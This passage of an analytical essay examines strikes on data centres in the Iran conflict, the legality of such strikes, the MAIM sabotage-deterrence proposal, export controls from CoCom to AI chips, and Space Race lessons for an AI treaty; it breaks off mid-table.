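Iran's enemies also hit data centres. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck state-run Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces. On 6 April a strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University that supported Iran's AI platform. Israel claimed that the armed forces were using Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran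 top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

Iran also threatened data centres to deter attacks on its own infrastructure. On 3 April an Iranian general published satellite images of the Stargate campus, a $30 billion OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to strike it if Trump followed through on his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. Construction has mostly continued, but the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

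### When hospitals and armed forces share a data centre

A data centre that serves both hospitals and armed forces can be a lawful target, but the attacker needs good evidence that the armed forces use that particular building. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Just Security stresses that a contract is not enough evidence. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases, so the Gulf sites were unlikely to store it. They are more likely to have run military AI, because a nearby computer responds faster, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

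An attacker unsure whether a site is civilian or military must treat it as civilian, and so may not attack it to find out. Iranian state television nevertheless said the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, considered the target very likely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Just Security does not give a final verdict because the facts about military use are missing.

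If the armed forces do use the building, all of it becomes a military objective, but an attacker still may not strike it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that damage to civilian servers inside counts toward that harm, while the United States and Israel hold that it doesn't, because the building is a single target.

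On either view, the attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die or fall ill because a hospital lost its computer systems. Bank customers who can't see their balances count only if the outage leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. If an army can quickly switch to a backup site, disabling one site gains the attacker little, and heavy civilian harm is harder to justify. The rule protects hospitals less than it seems to, because cloud companies seldom reveal what runs in which building, so an attacker may not be able to foresee the harm.

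The American position is awkward for a country with so many of the world's AI data centres, because a Chinese commander who adopted it could disregard the civilian servers in any American data centre that the Pentagon was using. Keeping military work in separate buildings would reduce the danger, and the law already requires governments to take such precautions where feasible. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

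### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the vulnerability of data centres can be useful. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and would endanger every state if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project or threaten to, and the threat might be enough to stop the attempt. The newsletter calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The possible attacks range from covert hacking to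 missile strikes on data centres.

A simple calculation shows how strong the threat has to be. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful bid for dominance, C what it would lose if a rival wrecked the project, and q the chance that a rival does so in time. The bid pays on average if (1 − q)V is greater than qC, so the threat deters only when

q > V/(V + C).

If the prize is worth three times the possible loss, q must be above 75%. To carry out the threat, the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack and then succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of happening given the one before it, q is about 73%, which is just too low. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that modest doubt about each step can bring q below the threshold.

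Critics doubt all of these steps. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A government might not see a dangerous project in time, and nobody has settled when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. An attack could also escalate into a wider war, which makes the threat less believable between nuclear powers. The nuclear comparison is weak because MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on an estimate of what its rival is about to build, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened.

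*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone. This is too strong as a general claim, since every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. But an equilibrium in which governments sometimes risk secret projects and sometimes bomb suspected ones without confirmation would hardly be stable, and the essay's worry about miscalculation is reasonable.

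Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. Threats of sabotage would then exist whether or not anyone recommended them, and governments could only choose how stable to make the situation. To make it more stable, the original paper suggests agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. The argument is a good answer to people who would rather do without MAIM, but it is less convincing on whether the threat would work, because a government may badly want to stop its rival and still be afraid to bomb it.

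The Gulf attacks suggest sabotage can succeed. Cheap drones disabled data centres for more than six months, and Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings or air defences would reliably stop a sustained swarm. But Iran was already under attack when it struck, so its attacks are weak evidence about whether China would bomb an American AI laboratory in peacetime. Amazon's customers also moved their work elsewhere, and an AI company with several sites might do the same.

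### Why a pact would weaken the threat

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each rival to be able to destroy the data centres that a pact would protect. If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's data centres, and each believed the other, the perceived chance of an attack would fall toward zero and MAIM would deter nobody. India and Pakistan did not have to choose between a pact and deterrence, because each deters the other with nuclear weapons, which remain as threatening as before when each promises to spare the other's reactors.

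A narrower pact could protect the data centres that serve hospitals and banks without covering those that train frontier models. But a company can use many of the same chips for both jobs, so the pact would need inspectors to check how they were being used. The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities operates without inspectors.

The two governments could also treat a data centre as off limits only while its owner keeps to agreed caps on frontier training and lets the other side check. They would then rely on verification instead of the threat of sabotage. A government that doubts sabotage would work gives up little by signing. China has far less compute than the United States, so it is more likely to need to stop a rival and has more reason to keep the threat.

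## Export controls on strategic technology, from CoCom to AI chips

Governments can use export controls to try to keep advanced chips out of a rival's data centres without bombing them. Western governments used such controls to deny technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and the United States has used them against China's AI industry since 2022. A government can impose export controls without its rival's agreement, but it needs help from everyone else who makes the technology, and that help has often been hard to get.

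### How CoCom worked

The United States and its main allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in late 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test. It operated under an informal understanding, without a treaty. By its last years it had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO.

The members kept three lists: one for nuclear equipment, one for weapons, and an industrial list for dual-use goods, such as computers, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. For the least sensitive goods, a government could decide alone or expect the others to approve its request.

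Each CoCom member government enforced the rules on its own companies. CoCom had 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to inspect or fine anyone. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 review of American export controls, found that members interpreted the same technical limits differently. An American company that was unsure whether a machine was restricted tended to refuse the order or ask for approval, while a foreign competitor was more likely to ship it. European officials told the National Academies that the lists of controlled items were too long to enforce and that reviews tended to add items instead of removing them.

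The allies had little choice at first, because a 1951 law let the United States cut off aid to countries that traded with the Soviet bloc. The threat weakened as Europe and Japan grew richer and wanted to sell to the East.

### Toshiba–Kongsberg and other leaks

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on the control list, and Norway's recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

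A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, and American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to track. Washington imposed sanctions on both suppliers. The Soviet Union had already been using the machines for years when Japan tightened its controls. Japan raised the prison term for such violations from one year to five and promised to double its export-screening staff to 103, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a January 1988 report.

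Most smugglers hid their activities more carefully. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 front companies in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 he tried to send seven large American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

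In files that a KGB officer gave to the West in 1981, Soviet officials reported that their collectors had satisfied more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. They estimated that about 70% of the items were under export control. The panel warned that the officials may have exaggerated their success.

### The effect on Soviet computing

Despite this effort, the National Academies panel estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. Much of the research attributes this gap more to the Soviet system than to the embargo.

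*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) attributes the Soviet lag in computers mainly to decisions in Moscow. Soviet engineers had a digital computer working by 1951, ahead of the rest of continental Europe. But planners saw little use for computers outside science and engineering, and the armed forces didn't press for better ones. Factories earned rewards for the number of processors they made, so they neglected repairs and software. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or days in the United States. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning and ran it for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen.

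Stolen machines went into the same system. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be competing for the same IBM computer. The National Academies panel suspected that relying on Western equipment, much of it outdated, had put the Soviets further behind.

A paper from the Hoover Institution reports that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was large. *Cold War Computer Arms Race*, published by the US Marine Corps University, is more favourable, treating the computer embargo as part of a successful American strategy and recommending a similar campaign to deter China and Russia. No one can test what would have happened without CoCom, and the two explanations are compatible. The embargo probably widened a gap that Soviet policy had opened, but its supporters can't credit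 it with the full five to ten years.

The panel also thought that losing a few units of most products hardly mattered, because copying a chip depends on mastering the process that makes it. It worried more about equipment that could mass-produce other hardware, such as precision grinders for ball bearings. By that reasoning, governments should guard chipmaking tools more closely than chips. But a buyer can train a model on AI chips without knowing how to copy them, so the number that gets through matters a great deal.

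### Wassenaar has no veto over exports

CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members wanted to bring Russia into world markets. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and has no target country. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to license. France can therefore object to a Japanese sale to Moscow but can no longer block it, as it could under CoCom.

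Because Wassenaar's control lists change by consensus, one member can still block an update. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes accusations that Russia has done this. The United States therefore can't count on Wassenaar to keep up with AI chips. It has relied on its own law and on similar restrictions in Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment.

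### The chip rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. BIS has repeatedly revised the rules as companies found ways around them.

The original limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, roughly the processing power for a given area of chip. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, and on more chipmaking tools and foreign-made products, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls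 on Advanced Computing* (2024). Controlling foreign-made products lets the United States restrict companies whose own governments never agreed to the rule.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

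The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). CoCom needed 17 governments to agree, but this rule divided officials within a single administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for it against advisers who were wary of commercial warfare with Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

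### The H200 sales

While BIS was closing these gaps, Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Officials seem to have concluded that a complete ban was speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They hoped that selling an older chip would slow that industry while China still couldn't buy the newest designs.

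The formal terms followed in January 2026. BIS would judge each application separately, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Each chip had to pass through the United States, where it was independently tested and the government collected a 25% tariff.

Beijing then imposed its own limits. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. China's economic planning agency insisted on approving each purchase. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, ByteDance and Tencent eventually received about 10,000 chips each, and a few other companies got similar amounts.

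Nvidia has not said how many H200s it shipped in total. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. It also puts Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. If that had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price, so either Nvidia sold many of them in other quarters or the Hong Kong figure is wrong. The best available estimate is that tens of thousands of H200s reached the mainland and several hundred thousand stopped in Hong Kong.

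On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy and that he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. US policy therefore still allowed China to buy the H200, but Beijing was letting in very few and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

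### Cutting off the models

In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it was so good at hacking, and had later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. The administration barred foreign nationals from using either model. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Anthropic had to disable both. The company presumably could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The government later reversed the order.

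CoCom aimed its restrictions at one bloc, while this order cut off America's allies as well. It also took effect far faster than any chip rule could, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall a chip it has sold. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so neither government could withdraw them once other people had copies.

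### How far behind China is

The controls seem to have worked if we judge them by chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China by Epoch AI's count, which doesn't include what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Reports from inside China also suggest a shortage. In a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company had repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Chinese chips are used more for running finished models than for training new ones.

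China's lag in AI models, six to seven months by ChinaTalk's estimate, is much shorter than the Soviet lag of five to ten years. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because outsiders can test only the models that companies release, and Anthropic withheld Mythos. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which can raise its scores on standard tests without making it as good as the stronger model on unfamiliar work.

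A lag in months is also hard to interpret when the technology is moving quickly. A country seven months behind has half as much of some ability if that ability doubles every seven months, but only a quarter if it doubles every three and a half. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on chips.

Chip controls have clearly made it harder for China to train and run models on a large scale, but it is much less clear that they have kept China from building good models. The controls can't stop Chinese laboratories from learning by watching American ones, which ChinaTalk estimates roughly halves their lag.

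### Bargaining power or lost trust

Bessent argues for denial on defensive grounds. He calls American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI and says they need the best chips to keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Even a lead of a few months could be valuable if American companies used it to fix weaknesses that a hostile model might exploit. The chip rules would also allow them to use that time to extend their lead.

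Washington can also use controls to bargain. In November 2025 it suspended a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, as part of trade talks with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Business Times' *Nvidia fallout puts trade truce to the test as Xi welcomes Trump* (2026) reports that renewing the two countries' truce, which expires in January, depends largely on the United States pausing new technology restrictions. But controls help in bargaining only if the government is willing to lift them. If Bessent is right that national safety depends on the lead in chips, Washington can't give up much of that lead in a deal. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth minerals, which the Soviet Union could not do on nearly the same scale.

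Huang made the opposing argument for years. According to *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China* (Rogers, 2026), he told Trump that keeping China dependent on American chips would preserve American dominance. A ban, on this argument, gives Chinese companies a guaranteed home market and a strong reason to improve. The H200 sales partly tested this argument, and the result fully supported neither side. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong could have added nearly a third. Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own industry, so offering the chips did not restore China's dependence. The earlier bans may have convinced Beijing never to depend on American chips again, or it may have wanted independence all along.

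The Cold War gives only limited support to the reasonable worry that export controls damage the trust that agreements need. Mikhail Gorbachev complained in 1989 that CoCom had badly damaged East–West relations. Yet he had signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, the same year the Toshiba affair became a scandal. The treaty and the export controls could coexist because the treaty limited missiles, while CoCom withheld other things, such as computers. With AI, Washington is withholding chips, and most proposed agreements would count chips too, so China would be agreeing to limits on something it already has too little of.

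The assurance game from the first section shows how controls could make China more willing to accept a deal and the United States less interested in offering one. Suppose both start with a score of 2 for racing alone, so each will pace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A shortage of chips might lower China's score to 1, and China would then pace if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that the United States would too. But if the larger lead raised the American score to 2.5, the United States would need to see more than a two-in-three chance that China would pace.

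Washington could instead sell chips on condition that China let inspectors see how it used them, much as the non-proliferation bargain gives countries civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. The H200 would be a poor inducement, since China has already turned away most of the H200s it was offered. Nvidia's newer chips, which Trump has so far refused to let China buy, would be a better one.

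## The Space Race and the Outer Space Treaty

While CoCom was keeping American computers out of the Soviet Union, President John F. Kennedy twice offered to go to the Moon with the Soviets. Nothing came of the offers, but in 1967 the two governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, which still governs space. American officials now cite the race to the Moon as an example for AI. The treaty is a more useful precedent for anyone who wants an international agreement on AI, although it settled easier questions than AI raises.

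### The decision to race

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower thought it unwise to compete for prestige in space and did little in response. In *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology), the historian John Logsdon dates the turning point to 12 April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A week later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

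In a memorandum that month, the head of NASA and the defense secretary frankly told Kennedy that successes like Gagarin's brought national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was "marginal or economically unjustified" (Ezell and Ezell, *Competition Versus Cooperation*, part of a NASA history). A Moon landing would bring such prestige because everyone would know who had got there first.

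The Apollo Moon programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. It cost more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation, by Logsdon's figures. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at roughly 4.4% in 1966, as Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)* notes. Apollo and related programmes accounted for nearly three-fifths of NASA's spending from 1960 to 1973. If their share was the same in 1966, they used about 2.5% of the federal budget that year.

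The Soviet Union approved its own crewed Moon programme only on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. Until then its leaders had doubted that the Americans were serious. Logsdon said in a talk that the United States "was racing only itself", according to the astronomy blog Seattle Astronomy (2015).

The US government could not easily have known this, because American analysts knew little about the Soviet programme. Soviet engineers, however, could learn a good deal about NASA's from American trade journals. Governments could make the same mistake with AI, since neither the US nor China can be sure what the other's companies have built but not released.

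### Kennedy's offers of a joint mission

Kennedy had hoped for cooperation when he took office. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, less than two weeks after his speech to Congress, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together. According to Ezell and Ezell, Khrushchev said "all right" and then changed his mind. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that he first said no, then "Why not?", and then apparently changed his mind again. The rockets that carried cosmonauts also had military uses, so sharing them raised the question of disarmament, on which the two sides were far apart.

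Kennedy repeated the offer in public on 20 September 1963, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October and had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Kennedy saw a joint mission as a possible next step, and he also worried about Apollo's cost. His speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger had added the idea to a draft on impulse, forgetting that Kennedy had already proposed it in Vienna. But Kennedy was serious enough to order NASA on 12 November to start planning for cooperation.

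The White House had not prepared Congress for Kennedy's offer to cooperate in space. Olin Teague, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on manned space flight, told his staff that he would just as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". The offer also weakened Kennedy's case for funding the race, and another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion he had requested.

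Early in 1964, Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, raised the further danger that the Soviets might draw out the negotiations, wait for the Americans to hesitate, and then race ahead alone. Frye thought this unlikely because he saw no large Soviet effort to land a man on the Moon, and he was right about that. A government considering a pause in AI development during negotiations has the same worry, and it has better evidence than Frye had that its rival is working on the technology.

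Soviet diplomats praised the speech, but their government showed little public interest in the offer. Logsdon says that advisers talked Khrushchev out of it because they feared revealing that the Soviet Union could not yet send people to the Moon. But *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports that Khrushchev's son Sergei said in 1997 that his father had decided in early November 1963 to accept. According to ZNetwork, a left-wing website, Sergei explained that the Soviet Union would gain more from seeing American technology than it would lose by showing its own. This is one man's account, given more than thirty years later, and historians have yet to find documents that confirm it.

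Kennedy's assassination on 22 November ended the matter. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson, the new president, and the Soviet rocket forces firmly opposed the plan. In the United States, Apollo became a memorial to Kennedy, and nobody in Washington was likely to agree to share it with the Soviet Union.

In the same speech, Kennedy also accepted a Soviet suggestion to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft, as Smith (1963) reported that day for the news agency UPI in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. This proposal was much more successful than the joint mission. On 17 October the General Assembly unanimously called on all countries to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and on 13 December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space. The ban let both countries continue their rocket programmes as before,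 whereas a joint mission would have required them to open those programmes up.

### What the treaty requires

The General Assembly's resolutions were not binding, but the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) turned their main points into law. It opened for signature on 27 January and came into force that October. More than 110 countries have joined, including China in 1983.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any country to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other part of outer space. Article IV forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, though military personnel may do scientific research there. In orbit, however, the treaty allows spy satellites and conventional weapons, and a nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target.

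The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. Article VI was the compromise. It allows companies to operate in space, but makes each government responsible for what its companies do and requires it to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". The United States, for example, licenses private rocket launches.

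Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country that launches an object is liable for the damage the object does to other countries or their people. A 1972 convention set out how to make a claim. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

Article XII allows inspection, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Given reasonable notice, each party must open its stations and vehicles there to representatives of any other party that does the same. Nobody has yet built a station on the Moon. Any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

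### Why Washington and Moscow signed

The Outer Space Treaty required very little of the United States or the Soviet Union. Neither had put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and neither had much reason to, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. Both countries already had hundreds of missiles that could reach the other, which the treaty did not restrict. It also let them keep their spy satellites. The United States had begun to worry about damage to these in 1962, when one of its own nuclear tests in space damaged several satellites.

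The Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims protected whichever country lost the race to the Moon. When the treaty opened for signature in January 1967, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of landing first, so each could see the value of a rule that stopped the winner from claiming the Moon. Such a bargain is harder to reach once one side is clearly ahead, as the United States now is in AI chips.

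Neither country could fully verify the ban on orbital weapons. Radar and telescopes can track a satellite from the ground, but they can't detect whether it carries a warhead. This limited verification was adequate because a secret violation would have gained so little. The formula for deterring an AI project by sabotage also applies to cheating on a treaty, if the chance of getting caught replaces the chance that a rival wrecks the project. For a country with hundreds of missiles, a few bombs in orbit might be worth a tenth of what it would lose if caught, and a 10% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it. If a secret lead in frontier AI were worth three times what the country would lose if caught, the chance of detection would have to be above 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning, a weak check that was adequate in 1967 might be useless for AI.

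The Soviet Union soon tested the treaty's wording. In November 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviets seemed to be developing a weapon that would enter a low orbit. He said it would not break the treaty because it would drop its warhead before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union deployed the system in 1969 and kept it until 1983. The treaty survived partly because the United States chose to read it narrowly.

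The treaty did not slow the race to the Moon. None of its articles limited rockets, spending or flights. Apollo's spending had peaked in 1966, before the treaty was signed, and it fell as NASA moved from developing the equipment to using it. Americans landed in July 1969, and the Soviet Union kept trying to build its own Moon rocket into the 1970s. The race ended because the United States won it. Logsdon writes that the programme lost momentum quickly once NASA had met Kennedy's deadline, and the White House cancelled three planned landings.

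### Two camps on the Moon

No country is publicly known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024, however, the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, but in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing them in orbit. China abstained from the vote.

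No country has claimed territory on the Moon, but governments disagree about mining there. In 2020, the United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. China and Russia are leading a separate project to build a base, the International Lunar Research Station. In *Space isn't all about the 'race'*, Cotterell counted 44 signatories to the Accords in autumn 2024 and 13 countries in the project led by China and Russia, with no country in both.

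Thailand and Senegal have since joined both, so the division is less rigid than it looked. Neither arrangement is legally binding, and both sides still accept the 1967 treaty. But the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 US law, restricts NASA spending on cooperation with China unless Congress approves. If both camps build at the lunar south pole, where they hope to find ice, Article XII will give each a right to visit the other's station, and keeping that promise would require a real sacrifice for the first time.

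American officials also talk of a race with China to return to the Moon, but NASA's budget doesn't suggest one. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calculates that NASA has spent about $6 billion a year on its Artemis Moon programme since 2017, compared with roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, at Apollo's peak. NASA can now buy rockets from private companies and use facilities it already has, so the difference in spending overstates the difference in effort. Even so, spending is probably better evidence than speeches of whether a country is racing.

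### The comparison with AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it must win "just like we won the space race". The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also likened the contest to the space race but thought more was at stake, because it would decide who the century's superpowers were. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, told Congress in April 2025: "We are in a race, and we must win."

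The higher stakes make the comparison less reassuring than the White House suggests. Kennedy's advisers wanted prestige, and the Soviet Union could lose the race without becoming less safe. If AI brings the military advantages the plan describes, the losing side would have much more to fear and more reason to cheat, steal or attack.

Three days after the plan came out, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. ZNetwork compares this to Kennedy's offers, with the United States now in Khrushchev's position. The comparison only partly fits, because Kennedy offered his main rival a share in a project his government was paying for, while Li invited every country to join an organisation and did not offer to share a frontier model under development.

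*Beyond the Space Race*, an essay by Max Scott for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues against comparing AI development to the space race. Scott points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, whereas AI development is continuous, so it is hard to say who has won. Even "artificial general intelligence", which many people call the goal, has no agreed definition. Scott adds that the space race had two contestants, while governments, companies and researchers in many countries are shaping AI. He also expects AI to affect every part of the economy, whereas space technology mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace.

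Scott is right about the spread of AI, but his point about the number of contestants is weaker for frontier models, because the United States and China train nearly all of them. The two governments could therefore settle much between themselves, even if rules for everyday uses of AI needed many more countries. The breadth of AI's effects is a bigger obstacle. A rule about the Moon interfered with hardly anyone's business in 1967, but a rule about AI could immediately affect banks, hospitals and factories.

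Ownership is another difference, and Scott only touches on it. Kennedy could offer to share Apollo because his government was paying for it, and Congress still nearly punished him. Trump could not promise to share OpenAI's or Anthropic's work with Xi without the companies' consent or new legal powers.

Logsdon reaches a similar conclusion from the history of Apollo. He writes that going to the Moon required no major technological innovations and no changes in human behaviour, only a very expensive use of existing knowledge. He thinks very few other national goals are like that. AI isn't, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

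Supporters of the comparison can reply that AI has milestones too. One might be the first model that can do AI research without human help, and another the first that can break into well-defended networks on its own. Governments could use such thresholds in a treaty, for example by agreeing to begin inspections when a model reaches one. This reasonably answers the complaint that AI has no definite stages, but the thresholds would work differently from a Moon landing. The Soviets would have wanted the world to see a landing, while a company could pass an AI threshold secretly. The first landing also ended the space race, whereas a model that could do AI research would probably speed up the AI race.

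### An AI treaty on the same pattern

The drafters of an AI treaty could start by restricting things that neither side has built or much wants, as the 1963 resolutions did. The table compares the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit with three possible bans on AI.

| Ban | Does anyone have it? | Does anyone want it? | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | No | Hardly | Partly, by tracking satellites |
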